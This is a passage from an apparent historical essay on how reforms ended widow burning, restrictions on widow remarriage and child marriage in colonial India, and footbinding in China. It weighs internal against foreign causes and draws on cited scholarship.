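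Answering this requires looking at places where one of the causes was missing. Bengal had active reformers and an unwilling government from 1818 to 1829, and the returns at the end of that period still showed more burnings than in 1815. Hyderabad had a prohibition but little commitment to it. In Jaipur, nobles and pandits who disapproved of sati worked with an agent backed by the Company to get a ban that Major thinks had real support. These cases fit the middle column fairly well.

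In Jessore one determined magistrate ended the burnings, and there is no sign that local reformers had much to do with it. Metcalfe seems to have ended them in Delhi without local reformers too. Sati was a rare and public act that a policeman could interrupt, so a willing ruler alone may have had a much better chance of ending it than the 30 per cent in the invented table. It is harder to see how either man could have made families treat widows well.

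The willing ruler could also be Indian. In 1847 the Company sent a letter about sati to the rulers of Bundelkhand, the region that included Churcarie. One of them, Maharaja Bennick Rao, answered that the letter had given him much satisfaction. The British took this for a polite evasion until they discovered that he had abolished sati some years before anyone asked him to. He may have had the example of British India in mind.

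## Indian reformers who sought laws from a reluctant colonial state

Indian reformers needed the British to pass their laws, but the British were wary of interfering with Hindu custom again after banning sati in 1829. The reformers nevertheless asked for and obtained the Hindu Widows' Remarriage Act of 1856, the Age of Consent Act of 1891 and the Child Marriage Restraint Act of 1929. The sati ban would probably have come without Roy, but it seems much less likely that the British would have passed these three laws if no Indian had asked for them.

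### A verse for widows

The ban on sati did nothing to improve a widow's life after her husband's death. The proceedings of the Legislative Council of India record that J. P. Grant, a British member, read the council a Hindu gentleman's account of the rules for a respectable widow in November 1855. She could eat only one coarse meal a day, and twice a month she had to go without food and water for a day and a night, even if she was severely ill. Some of these widows were five years old. The problem mainly concerned the upper castes, since the lower castes mostly let widows remarry. In *The Widow and Her Rights Redefined*, Nair (2025) makes the same point about the century's debates about women in general.

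Ishwar Chandra Vidyasagar, the principal of the Sanskrit College in Calcutta, led the campaign to let high-caste widows marry again. According to Zafar's *Social Reform in Colonial Bengal* (2014), he had married an eight-year-old when he was fourteen. His biographers say that he once visited a childhood friend, widowed in her early teens, and found her starving through a widow's fast. In an 1850 essay against child marriage, he described marriage as the joining of two souls. Five years later, in two tracts on widows, he relied heavily on scripture because he thought Bengalis might come to accept widow marriage as a religious duty but not as a civic one.

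His chief text was a verse from a law code ascribed to the sage Parashara. Live History India's *Marking a Milestone* translates it as allowing a woman to marry again if her husband disappears, dies, retires from the world, proves impotent or becomes an outcast. Parashara's code was supposed to be the law for the Kali Yuga, the present and worst of the world's four ages. A reformer could therefore honour Manu, whom Roy had placed above any number of other lawgivers, and still argue that Manu wrote his rules for better times.

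Custom was a bigger obstacle. Vidyasagar had only one verse to set against the practice of nearly every high-caste family, and the orthodox petitioners of 1830 had argued that very old custom is as sacred as any text. He therefore attacked custom itself, blaming it for the usual misreading of scripture. He also wrote about the abortions and prostitution that widows resorted to in desperation, and he held men responsible. In his best-known passage he wonders what crimes women must have committed to be born in India.

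Some opponents replied that a woman lost her husband because of sins in an earlier life and would lose a second husband too. Others asked which husband would have her in the afterlife, or warned that wives would murder their husbands to marry someone else.

### Sixty thousand signatures against five thousand

Hindus had tried before to change the custom that kept widows from remarrying. Grant told the council that Raghunandan, the sixteenth-century jurist, had resolved to find his own widowed daughter a second husband, but failed. In the mid-eighteenth century Raja Rajballabh of Dacca obtained a favourable opinion from many pandits, but he also failed. An assembly of pandits in Poona once allowed a high-caste widow to remarry. In Calcutta, about ten years before the bill, a rich man who was not a radical offered a large sum to the first person brave enough to marry a widow.

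Grant explained that a caste can change its customs if a great majority agrees, but that reforms begin with a minority, and the majority had always been able to stop them. He said the council could free the minority, "even if that minority consist but of a single family".

Under the Company's courts, a family that defied the majority's custom now also risked having a judge declare a widow's remarriage void and the children of that marriage illegitimate. Grant knew of no decided case, but according to the English textbooks on Hindu law, widows could not remarry, and he was sure that judges would follow them. So the reformers needed the British partly because the British had taken over deciding what Hindu law was.

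British officials had already considered a law allowing widows to remarry. In 1837 the Indian Law Commission, with Grant as its secretary, suggested that the bar on remarriage led some widows to kill their newborn children. It consulted the Company's chief courts, which objected that a law would interfere with religion and upset the rules of inheritance. The Madras court also thought it would have no effect, which Grant pointed out was inconsistent with the other two objections. By 1855 Hindus were asking for the change. Sir James Colvile, the judge who seconded the bill, said he could have understood the objections if a member of the council had proposed it only because of his own views.

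The petitions went heavily against the reformers. By Grant's count in July 1856, the Legislative Council of India had received more than 40 petitions against the bill, with 50,000 to 60,000 signatures, and more than 25 in favour, with just over 5,000. A single opposing petition from lower Bengal, received that March, had a claimed total of more than 33,000 signatures.

Grant answered that none of the 60,000 had a personal interest in the matter, since the bill would not make anyone marry a widow. In fact, a dead man's heirs could have money at stake, but his answer is still a good reply to the charge of coercion, because disliking a marriage does not give people a right to have the courts annul it. His guess that a hundred Hindus silently agreed with each one who had signed is much weaker, because he had no evidence for it. He also said he would pass the bill even if he expected it to be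 a dead letter, "for the sake of the English name", which recalls Bentinck's wish for credit.

The Legislative Council of India passed the bill on 19 July 1856. No Indian voted on it. According to Hansard, Lord Albemarle complained that month that the council consisted entirely of servants of the Crown and the Company.

### The weddings that did not follow

A widow who remarried under the act lost whatever she had inherited from her first husband, as if she had died. Colvile defended this clause, arguing that Hindu law gave a widow the estate so that she could spend it on prayers and charity for her first husband's soul, and that a second husband had no claim to it. A late amendment let her keep the estate if she had express permission to remarry.

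The clause caused trouble for women it was not meant to affect. Widows in many lower castes could already remarry by custom, and the courts later disagreed about whether they too lost their property when they did. Where the stricter view prevailed, a law meant to help widows could leave some of them poorer. In a judgment reproduced by Indian Kanoon, a judge criticised an 1898 Bombay ruling for assuming that widows who remarried by custom had always lost the estate. In that judge's province, they had usually kept it.

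Few high-caste widows used their new freedom to remarry. The Better India reports that Vidyasagar arranged and paid for the first wedding in Calcutta, on 7 December 1856. Some critics have called the act almost a dead letter. Dasgupta and Mukherjee, in *She Could or She Didn't?*, reject the usual explanation that hardly any men were enlightened enough to marry a widow, because the 1881 census shows far too many single men. They look instead for reasons on the widows' side. The property clause is a likely cause, at least for widows with something to lose. Fear of relatives and neighbours must have mattered too, since a law that only permits something leaves the majority free to punish anyone who does it.

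Vidyasagar's next campaign shows how much reformers depended on the government's willingness to act. In 1857 he petitioned against the polygamy of the Kulin Brahmins, which Roy had also condemned. Indian Culture's *Ishwar Chandra Vidyasagar* puts the signatures at 25,000, about five times as many as had supported widow remarriage. Then the soldiers rebelled, and the British decided to leave Indian family law alone for a few decades. Without their support the campaign failed, and Vidyasagar died in 1891 without getting a law against polygamy.

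### Rukhmabai, Phulmoni and the age of consent

Behramji Malabari, a journalist in Bombay, reopened the question of child marriage in 1884 by sending his notes on it to officials and prominent Indians across the country. He was a Parsi, from a community of Persian descent with its own religion, so he was outside the society whose customs he attacked. The government consulted widely and declined to act. Malabari then took his campaign to London, where he found influential supporters.

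Meanwhile a court case in Bombay had made the subject famous. Rukhmabai's family had married her off as a child, and as an adult she refused to live with her husband, Dadaji Bhikaji, who sued her. Justice Pinhey ruled for her in 1885, but a later court ordered her to live with him. Her letters to The Times of India on the treatment of Hindu wives drew a response from Queen Victoria, according to The Kiplings and India's *Rukhmabai and Age of Consent Debates*. In 1888 she paid Dadaji 2,000 rupees to drop his claim, and he soon married someone else, according to Homegrown's *Rukhmabai*.

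Many Indians saw Pinhey's judgment as interference by a foreign government in Hindu law. Agents of Ishq reports that the Marathi newspaper *Kesari* mocked him as a great sage who had composed a new Hindu scripture. But the remedy that these critics defended and Pinhey wanted to restrict, a husband's suit for the restitution of conjugal rights, came from English church courts. Pinhey had said that it had no basis in Hindu law.

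In 1889 a child bride in Bengal named Phulmoni bled to death after her husband, Hari Maiti, a man in his thirties, raped her. The penal code of 1860 treated sex with a wife as rape only if she was under 10, and Sarkar's *Intimate Violence in Colonial Bengal* (2020) notes that witnesses at his trial put her age between 10 and 11½. The court could therefore convict him only of a lesser offence, and it sentenced him to a year's hard labour.

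The bill that followed raised the age of consent from ten to twelve but did not regulate marriage. Women who petitioned the government wanted more. A group of women doctors sent the viceroy a list of child wives who had been injured or had died, and asked him for a minimum age of fourteen.

Many orthodox Hindus objected that the bill would turn a religious duty into a crime. They believed that a wife's first menstruation, which could come before she was twelve, was the natural sign for married life to begin. M. G. Ranade and R. G. Bhandarkar, reformers in Bombay, replied that the oldest Hindu texts did not support early consummation.

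Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a nationalist leader from Poona, objected for a different reason. According to IASPoint's *Unit 38. Nationalist and Congress Leaders*, he held that an alien, Christian government had no right to legislate on Hindu customs and that reform had to come from within Indian society. He was not defending child marriage, since in 1890 he had proposed that reformers pledge not to marry off their daughters before sixteen, a far higher age than the government's.

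Tilak had a point that no one could rebut with Grant's arguments of 1856. The widow remarriage law left its opponents alone, but this one threatened them with prison under a government they could not vote out. Yet his principle would also have ruled out the ban on sati, and the government had already set an age of ten in the penal code without anyone's permission. A pledge was a good test of the reformers' sincerity, but it did nothing for a girl whose father declined to sign, and a girl in Phulmoni's position could not wait for Hindu opinion to change.

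The government passed the act in March 1891. Sarkar thinks such legal reforms grew more out of public debates among Indians than out of colonial initiative. The sequence here supports that, since Malabari, Rukhmabai and newspaper writers had been arguing for years before officials drafted a bill.

There is little sign that the act protected many girls. COVE cites the memoir of a former child bride named Sen, who recalled having to help cover up the death of an eleven-year-old whose husband had raped her. One case proves little, but others seem likely because the offence took place inside the home, the witnesses were relatives, and few families could document a girl's age. The court argued about Phulmoni's age even though her birth had been registered.

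The political consequences are better documented. Government prosecutors charged a Bengali newspaper, *Bangabasi*, with sedition over its attacks on the act, but did not get a conviction. DAKSH's *India's first sedition trial and age of consent* identifies the case as the country's first sedition trial. The reformers' annual Social Conference met alongside the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist organisation, until 1895, when Tilak's followers in Poona forced it out of the Congress pavilion. The government did not raise the age again until 1925.

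### Sarda's bill and Mayo's book

In February 1927 Har Bilas Sarda, an Indian member of the central Legislative Assembly, introduced a bill against child marriage. Most members of the assembly were elected by then, but few Indians had the vote and the viceroy could overrule the assembly. As passed in 1929, the law set minimum marriage ages of fourteen for girls and eighteen for boys in every religious community.

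Indian women campaigned for the bill on a scale that would have been impossible in 1891. Sebastian, in *Tracing the role of Women in the run up to Child Marriage*, describes how the All-India Women's Conference, allied with the Congress, lobbied with a survey of the harm done by child marriage. The Rani of Mandi told the conference in 1928 that the custom was common among Hindus and Muslims and that women had to stop it. The Begum of Bhopal, a Muslim, backed a committee to follow the bill's progress. Women's organisations generally thought girls under sixteen should not have sexual relations at all, so fourteen was a compromise, but thousands of conservative Hindus and Muslims still protested against it.

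A few months after Sarda introduced his bill, the American journalist Katherine Mayo published *Mother India*. She blamed India's poverty and weakness on Hindu sexual customs, especially child marriage, and used them to argue that Indians were unfit to rule themselves. Gandhi called the book a drain inspector's report. It caused an international uproar that could have set Indians against reform, as the act of 1891 had set many against the reformers.

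The historian Mrinalini Sinha argues in *Specters of Mother India* (2006) that Indian critics answered Mayo by calling the colonial government the main obstacle to reform, since it had been stalling bills on child marriage for years. Sarda's bill gave them a way to prove this. If an Indian politician proposed the law and Indian women demanded it while the British delayed it, Mayo was wrong about who was blocking reform. Women's organisations could support the bill as patriots, and they claimed to speak for Indian women of every religion.

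Sinha's argument explains why nationalists who would once have sided with Tilak now wanted a law. But the bill and the women's organisations both existed before Mayo's book, so the reform did not originate with her. Her book made it harder for the government and Indian politicians to do nothing. As with Roy's remarks about the contempt of civilised nations, foreign opinion put pressure on people who already had the idea.

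### Whether families obeyed

The act was weak. Child marriages remained valid once performed, the state rarely intervened, and Sebastian says people treated the small fines as an addition to the dowry. Families also had six months' warning, because the government announced the act in September 1929 and brought it into force the following April.

Many families used the time to marry off their daughters. *Impact of British Colonial Gender Reform on Early Female Marriages* (Roy and Tam, 2025) compares census figures from British India with those from the princely states, where the act did not apply. In 1931 the marriage rate among girls aged five to ten was 18 to 25 per cent higher in British India than the comparison would predict. The earlier rate was 104 per thousand, so the difference amounts to roughly 19 to 26 extra child wives per thousand girls of that age. Some high-caste families were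 reportedly so desperate to beat the deadline that they accepted lower-caste bridegrooms.

The long-run results look much better. Roy and Tam estimate that in the period from 1961 to 1981 the act had cut marriage among girls aged ten to fifteen by 51 per cent relative to 1921. In later surveys, women in formerly British districts had also married about four months later, on average, than women in neighbouring districts that had belonged to princely states.

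Small fines seem unlikely to have done all this, especially as the same laws had covered both kinds of district for decades by then. British and princely districts may have been diverging for other reasons, although Roy and Tam check for several. They cannot identify the mechanism, but they find that compliance in 1931 was better in towns and in regions with more Protestant missions. This suggests that the act worked mainly where families were already half persuaded, and that their daughters then treated later marriage as normal. The Law Commissioners of 1837 had hoped for something similar from a widow remarriage law. They expected it to have little direct effect but thought it might lead to a change of feeling.

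### The price of borrowed authority

In 1856 and 1891 the reformers were a minority who could not win over their own community, so they turned to a colonial government that could legislate without its consent. This got them a law decades before they could have won a majority, but it also let their opponents object that the reform was foreign, without arguing about widows or girls. Only the British could enact the widow marriage law, though the main argument for it was a Sanskrit verse. The novelist Bankimchandra Chattopadhyay, who mocked Vidyasagar in print, thought Indians should settle the question of widow marriage without the British.

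Agnes writes in *Patriarchy, Sexuality, and Property* that these laws came to stand for the colonial state's commitment to protecting Indian women from a conservative society. Both the British, who wanted the credit, and the nationalists, who wanted someone to blame, called the laws British, so the Indians who had asked for them got less attention than they deserved. Roy and Tam still describe the act of 1929 as "imposed by the British," although they explain a few pages later that Sarda introduced it.

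The charge was true of some parts of these reforms and false of others, as the five components show.

| Component | Act of 1856 | Act of 1891 | Act of 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Mostly inside: Parashara's verse and earlier Hindu attempts | Mixed: Hindu texts, medical evidence and British law | Mostly inside: Indian arguments about health and schooling |
| Advocates | Inside: Vidyasagar and the Hindu petitioners | Mixed: Hindu reformers, a Parsi journalist and allies in London | Inside: Sarda and the women's organisations |
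| Authority | Outside: a council with no Indian members | Outside: a council under British control | Mixed: a mostly elected assembly under a British viceroy |
| Pressure | Inside but weak: about 5,000 signatures | Mixed: outcry in India and Britain | Mixed: Indian lobbying, and embarrassment over Mayo's book |
| Compliance | Inside: very few weddings | Mostly inside: probably poor | Mostly inside: evasion, then slow change |

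Tilak's complaint was about the authority row of the table, and he was right about that, but his opponents could have pointed to the other rows. By 1929 the authority was also partly Indian, and many nationalists supported the law. Orthodox Hindus and Muslims could still say that it violated their religion, but it was much harder to call it an English plot.

Of the three acts, the act of 1891 seems to have had the worst balance of benefit and harm. It protected few girls as far as anyone can tell, split the reformers from the nationalists and made officials more timid. The act of 1856 also achieved little in practice, but it forced nothing on anyone and made the children of the few who used it legitimate. The act of 1929 had the most effect and raised the fewest doubts about its legitimacy. The elected assembly may not be the only reason, because opinion had also had 38 years to change since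 1891. The earlier quarrels may have helped change it, since Phulmoni's death shocked people who would never have read a tract on scripture.

A minority seeking reform can also rely on the authority of local rulers. The princely states of Mysore and Baroda restricted child marriage in 1894 and 1904, well before British India did. Indian rulers imposed these laws, but their subjects had no more say in the matter than Bengalis had in 1856.

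## The campaign against footbinding, where foreigners could persuade but not legislate

The British could ban widow burning in Bengal because they ruled it. Western missionaries and merchants' wives could not legislate when they began campaigning against footbinding in China in the 1870s, and all the laws against it on the mainland came from China's own governments. By 1950 the custom, about a thousand years old, had almost disappeared. Foreigners had helped organise the campaign, contributed a useful technique and caused much embarrassment about the custom. Foreign trade had also brought cheap factory yarn, which may have done more than the campaign to end footbinding.

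### Bans without effect

A mother usually began binding her daughter's feet when the girl was between five and eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night, so that it grew into a bowed, pointed shape about four inches long. According to Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the first six to ten years were extremely painful, and the complications included ulcers, gangrene and paralysis. Mackie repeats an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died, though this seems very hard to verify.

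The first clear record of footbinding is an eleventh-century poem praising a palace dancer. The custom spread from the court to the upper classes and then to ordinary families, and by 1835 between 50 and 80 per cent of women had bound feet, depending on the place. The Chinese women who did not were mostly poor, and their families needed them to work in the fields or workshops.

The Manchus, who conquered China in 1644 and ruled it as the Qing dynasty, did not bind their daughters' feet and disliked the custom. Mackie says they tried to abolish it in 1665 with intimidating penalties and failed entirely. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022) mentions only a proposal for a ban in 1664, which the government withdrew. An emperor condemned binding again in 1838 but did not try to enforce his view, and Mackie lists another failed edict in 1847.

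The same dynasty had forced Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear a pigtail, on pain of death. Officials could inspect foreheads in the street, but binding went on inside the home, and in too many families for the police to interrupt it as they could a burning. Some Chinese also valued bound feet as a mark of difference from northern "barbarians", so a ban from Manchu rulers may have made the custom more attractive.

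Chinese writers had objected to footbinding long before any Western campaign. In the thirteenth century the scholar Che Ruoshui asked what use there was in making small, innocent children suffer such pain. In Li Ruzhen's early nineteenth-century novel *Flowers in the Mirror*, a merchant visits a country ruled by women, who bind his feet. Mackie finds that influential scholars condemned the practice throughout that century with no apparent effect. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought binding useless but felt they had to do it so their daughters could marry properly.

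### From Xiamen to the republic

In 1874 John Macgowan of the London Missionary Society started the first society against footbinding in Xiamen, a port on the south-east coast. Its members, who were Christian converts, promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries had adapted the idea from the American pledge to give up alcohol.

Chinese reformers founded their own societies in 1883 and 1895, but both collapsed because of local opposition. Kang Youwei, a Confucian scholar from the south, had helped found the first. Also in 1895, ten women of several nationalities founded the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai. Led by Alicia Little, the wife of a British merchant, they kept the society independent of any church so that it would appeal to educated Chinese who were not Christians. In 1897 Kang's student Liang Qichao and other reformers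 founded the Anti-Footbinding Society in Shanghai, which used the missionaries' double pledge and eventually had 300,000 members.

In 1898 Kang asked the emperor to abolish footbinding. The emperor, who was trying to modernise the whole government, issued a ban, but conservatives at court soon ended his reforms, including the ban. A more cautious edict followed in 1902, after foreign armies had put down the Boxer Rebellion, a rising against foreigners that the court had supported. By 1908 Chinese women had taken over the leadership of the Natural Foot Society. The new republic banned binding outright in 1912. Mackie says this ban succeeded in many places, but in the countryside binding remained a majority practice until the 1920s or 1930s, and officials were still trying to enforce prohibitions then.

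### How a pledge could end it

Little reported in 1899 that reform-minded Chinese women agreed binding was of no use "but could only be given up by degrees". Mackie thinks they were wrong that the change had to be gradual. On his account, families bound feet because men's families expected it of a respectable bride. If a mother stopped alone, her daughter would be healthy but nobody suitable would marry her, so the mother might go on binding even if she hated it. He compares such families to a standing audience. They would all be more comfortable sitting, but anyone who sits down alone can't see the stage.

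The solution is for many families to change at once. The invented figures below follow the logic of Mackie's diagram for a marriage market of about a hundred families. A family gets zero when every family binds.

| Other families that have given up binding | Value of binding a daughter's feet | Value of leaving them natural |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −12 |
| 30 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 |

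A family that stops binding alone loses 12 points. If about thirty families stop together and let their children marry one another, each is back at zero, and every further family that joins makes them better off than they were when everybody bound. At this stage a member would still gain 3 points by going back to binding, so the pledge had to be public, with the family's honour at stake if it broke its word. Beyond forty families, members no longer gain by going back, and even families that never signed the pledge do better not to bind their daughters' feet.

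Persuasion makes the change easier by lowering the tipping point. If lectures and pamphlets take 2.5 points off the value of binding and add 2 to the value of natural feet, the tipping point falls from forty families to twenty-five, and the thirty who have already pledged are enough to bring everyone else with them. A campaign can therefore persuade many people before any of them stop binding their daughters' feet.

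Mackie's assumption that binding becomes more valuable as it becomes rarer looks doubtful. He reasons that a girl with bound feet would stand out, but families who keep the pledge don't let their sons marry such girls, which should make binding less valuable. If so, the custom would collapse even sooner.

Mackie's theory has some support from Africa, where he hoped pledges could end female genital cutting. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60 per cent of the 70 women thought the practice should be abolished, but 66 per cent planned to have it done to their daughters. Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal had come up with the pledge themselves, without having heard of his article, and that it had worked in the first, Malicounda. This makes the mechanism believable, but it can't show that the same thing happened in China.

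### The figures from Ding county

Mackie's main statistics come from the American sociologist Sidney Gamble, who studied Ding county, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing. Gamble found that almost all the women born by 1889 had bound feet, as did nearly as many of those born in the following decade, but none of the girls born after 1919. Mackie treats these years of birth as calendar dates, giving the share of the population with bound feet as 99 per cent in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. Feet that had been bound for decades did not recover, so a county where nearly every woman had bound feet in 1899 would still have had thousands of such women in 1919.

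Mothers started binding their daughters' feet when the girls were about seven, an age that girls born in 1899 reached around 1906 and those born in 1919 reached around 1926. The custom therefore collapsed in Ding county over roughly twenty years. That is still very fast, as Mackie's theory predicts, but later than his wording suggests. The campaign had peaked around 1900, and by 1911 machines were spinning about a quarter of China's yarn.

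The Anti-Footbinding Society was too small to have ended footbinding across the country through its members alone. Its 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand of China's roughly 400 million people. Mackie argues that marriage markets overlap, so a town that has abandoned footbinding can lead the villages whose daughters marry into it to do the same. This may be right, but confirming it would require evidence from the villages.

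He has a better reply to the suggestion that binding simply faded as Chinese families became more modern. In a later survey of city dwellers, parents had chosen the spouse in 54 per cent of marriages between 1900 and 1938. Urban families had largely given up binding by 1900 or soon after, when parents still arranged most marriages.

### Shame before foreigners

In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that the moral case against practices like footbinding is usually familiar long before they end, and that they end when people start to find them dishonourable. Educated Chinese had seen bound feet as a sign of a good family, but once they began to compare China with other nations, they came to see them as a national disgrace.

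Appiah relies mainly on Kang, who told the emperor, "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding." A Carnegie Council reviewer of Appiah's book points out that Kang did mention the girls' suffering but was mainly concerned with China's reputation. The reviewer complains that Appiah's "honor" is too often a wish to look good and has little to do with living up to a principle. This is a fair criticism of the word, but it does not make the explanation false, since people may well give up a cruel custom for an unimpressive reason.

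Roy had also written about the contempt of civilised nations, but he was addressing his country's foreign rulers. Kang was addressing a Chinese court, and the foreigners in his argument were only onlookers. The court also had military reasons to care what foreigners thought. Japan had defeated China in 1895, and foreign troops occupied Beijing in 1900. After that, reformers presented natural feet as a way to strengthen the country against the next invasion. No power threatened China over footbinding in particular, but ridicule from weaker countries probably would not have had the same effect.

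Appiah's account is about the men who wrote memorials and the governments that read them. As rosehadshar complains, his chapter leaves out economics and seems to treat the prohibition of binding as the end of the practice. In Ding county, mothers kept binding feet for years after the edict of 1902, and most of them had probably never worried about what foreigners thought of China.

### Girls who spun

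The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed just under 1,800 elderly village women, the last generation with bound feet, according to CNN (2017). Girls had learned to spin yarn by hand at six or seven, about the age when their mothers bound their feet. Bossen argues that binding made sure a small child sat still at a boring task for many hours a day. Footbinding lasted longest where families could still earn something by making cloth at home, and it declined when cheap factory cloth arrived.

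Bossen and Gates's *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) opens with the memories of an eighty-year-old from Shaanxi, in the north-west, whom they call Lovely Flower. Her mother bound her feet, saying it was for marriage, and then put her to work spinning. Neighbours brought her cotton and paid her for the yarn in money or steamed bread. She also wove straw hats, which her father sold at the market. She was born in about 1928, so her mother must have bound her feet some twenty years after the republic's ban. Her story fits Mackie's theory and Bossen and Gates's equally well.

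Liang Qichao argued that Chinese women were idle and that bound feet helped keep them idle. The interviews suggest that he was badly wrong about the idleness. Melissa Brown, another anthropologist who worked on the surveys, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that daughters were "feeding themselves and more than one family member in addition". Liang, a reformer in Shanghai, apparently campaigned for village girls without knowing how they spent their days.

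Girls who did paid handwork were more likely to have bound feet, but how much more likely is uncertain. Bossen and Gates found that the odds of having bound feet were 2.144 times as high for girls who did handwork for income as for girls who did not, but they did not adjust for differences such as the mother's education. Brown and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips adjusted for such differences, using mostly the same surveys, and found that girls who made goods for sale were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet.

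These results are closer than they look, because odds and likelihoods are different measures. If 64 per cent of girls without paid handwork and 79 per cent of girls with it had bound feet, both figures would be about right. The results for Sichuan, in the south-west, are harder to reconcile. The two analyses give 2.519 and 1.05, which would be consistent only if more than nine in ten girls had bound feet whatever work they did. Some of that gap probably comes from the adjustments, which would mean that paid work mattered little in Sichuan.

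Girls with bound feet also did not produce more yarn per day than other girls, which is a problem for the theory that binding was meant to keep them at the wheel. Parents may have believed that binding helped, or they may have needed it only to get a restless six-year-old started. John Shepherd, whose *Footbinding as Fashion* explains the custom mainly by status, also finds no link between binding and the amount of commercial handwork across Hebei, the province that includes Ding county. However, his data are fairly coarse, and Bossen and Gates, who also studied Ding county, concluded that industry had ended binding there.

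In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023) combine marriage and work to explain the rise of footbinding. They argue that when men gained more chances to move up in society, the gap between good and bad husbands widened, and families competed harder for the good ones by binding their daughters' feet. Families did this less where they had more to lose by giving up a woman's labour. This is easiest to reconcile with Bossen and Gates if that labour was farm work, since a girl with bound feet could still spin but could do little work in a flooded rice field.

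### What would tell the explanations apart

One test of the campaign is whether parents who had heard the case against binding were more likely to stop. Gates told Mackie that the women she surveyed almost never remembered any direct propaganda against binding. In Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's data, 87 per cent of the women were illiterate and 96 per cent of their mothers had no education, so few families can have read a pamphlet. About two-thirds of the women had known as girls that the government prohibited binding, but they were no less likely to have bound feet than the rest.

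This is strong evidence against the idea that news of the bans persuaded individual parents, but much weaker evidence against Mackie's argument. If enough families in a marriage market stop binding, a mother who has never heard of the ban will stop too, because she can see that the neighbours' sons are marrying girls with natural feet. Girls whose mothers knew of the ban could then be just as likely to have bound feet as girls whose mothers did not, even if the campaign had started the change.

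Pamphlets, officials and factory yarn mostly reached the villages along the same roads, so their effects are hard to separate. A better test would compare marriage markets where a pledge society had recruited many families while hand spinning still paid well with those where factory cloth had ruined the spinners before any campaigner arrived. If binding stopped early in the first group, the campaign could work without the economic change, and if it stopped early in the second, the reverse was true. If it stopped only where both were present, they were joint causes.

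It would also help to know what happened where home spinning became profitable again. Bossen and Gates's explanation implies that some mothers there would have gone back to binding, whereas Mackie's implies that a marriage market that had switched to natural feet would not switch back. Mackie notes that Gates herself thought it peculiar that binding disappeared for good while other customs affecting women changed so unevenly. This seems to support his explanation.

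The campaign explains the decline of footbinding in the cities better than economic change does. The first anti-footbinding societies appeared before foreign yarn arrived in large quantities, and well-off urban families did not depend on their daughters' spinning. Factories hired too few women in these years to explain much of the decline. Bossen and Gates have better evidence for an economic explanation in the countryside, even if the effect is smaller than they first calculated.

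In Taiwan, a foreign power could legislate. Japan had ruled the island since 1895 and banned binding there in 1915. Between 1905 and 1920 the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68 to 11 per cent, according to *What led to the demise of foot binding*. Sparing young girls cannot alone explain so steep a fall, because most of the women who had bound feet in 1905 were still alive in 1920. A great many adults must have taken off their bindings. Japan's government could reach into villages, and it seems to have achieved in a few years what the Manchu emperors could not, although Taiwanese reformers had also been campaigning.

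### The boomerang and the handover

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink treat the campaign as a forerunner of modern human rights networks. The book is best known for describing the "boomerang pattern", in which activists whose own government will not listen turn to allies abroad, who persuade foreign states or international organisations to put pressure on that government.

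The footbinding campaign fits the pattern only loosely. Foreigners living in China organised first, and Chinese reformers took up their methods. Kang petitioned his own emperor and did not need to borrow a foreign government's authority, as Indian reformers did. He used foreign ridicule against Chinese conservatives, which is something like a boomerang, but he did not have to ask foreigners for it.

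Keck and Sikkink attribute the campaign's success largely to Chinese reformers, who made it their own. The reformers included natural feet in a programme for a stronger China, so a nationalist who resented the missionaries could still agree with them about binding. Keck and Sikkink contrast this with Kenya, a British colony where missionaries campaigned against genital cutting among the Kikuyu in the 1920s. Attempts to prohibit the practice made it a symbol of resistance. As Mackie also notes, Jomo Kenyatta, later the country's first president, used these attempts to rally the Kikuyu against British rule. Tilak had done something similar in India in 1891. The comparison suggests that not governing China may have helped the foreigners' campaign, though Kenya also differed in other ways, including that cutting was part of becoming an adult there.

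They also think international campaigns do best when the issue is bodily harm to vulnerable people and it is easy to see who is responsible. Footbinding clearly meets the first condition. It fits the second less well, because the people who did the harm were usually the girls' mothers, who thought they were securing their daughters' future. The pledge offered these mothers a way out without calling them wicked.

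Keck and Sikkink say that no economic change came at the right time to explain the end of binding. Bossen and Gates's interviews make that hard to maintain for the villages. rosehadshar, after a week of reading the secondary literature, concludes that the campaign probably ended binding years or even decades earlier in the cities, but that economic change made its end close to inevitable everywhere in the first half of the twentieth century. That seems too confident when paid handwork made binding perhaps only a quarter more likely. The essay adds that factory owners would eventually have preferred workers who could stand comfortably, which is plausible, but this pressure would have taken longer to end binding.

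The same essay argues that binding would have lasted decades longer in a China cut off from foreigners, until the country had its own industrial revolution or its culture changed in some unpredictable way. This seems right whichever explanation one prefers, because the pledge, the ridicule and the factory yarn all came from abroad. The objection to binding was Chinese, and Che Ruoshui had raised it six hundred years before the society in Xiamen, but no Chinese critic in all that time is known to have found a way for families to act on it together.

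## Homegrown reforms that drew on foreign ideas

People usually count Britain's campaign against the slave trade and India's movement against caste as internal reforms, since no outside power imposed them. Yet British abolitionists got much of their information about the trade from a schoolteacher in Philadelphia, and two of the most important Indian critics of caste drew on the English radical Thomas Paine and the American philosopher John Dewey. Borrowing this much shouldn't make a reform external, because by that standard there may be no internal reforms to study.

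### A schoolteacher in Philadelphia

Anthony Benezet was a Quaker, part of a Protestant group that opposes violence. He wrote eight works against slavery, the most influential of which was *Some historical account of Guinea* (Benezet, 1771). In them he gathered evidence that the slave trade was cruel, illegal and unnecessary. Much of this evidence came from European merchants and travellers who had seen the African coast and had no wish to discredit the trade.

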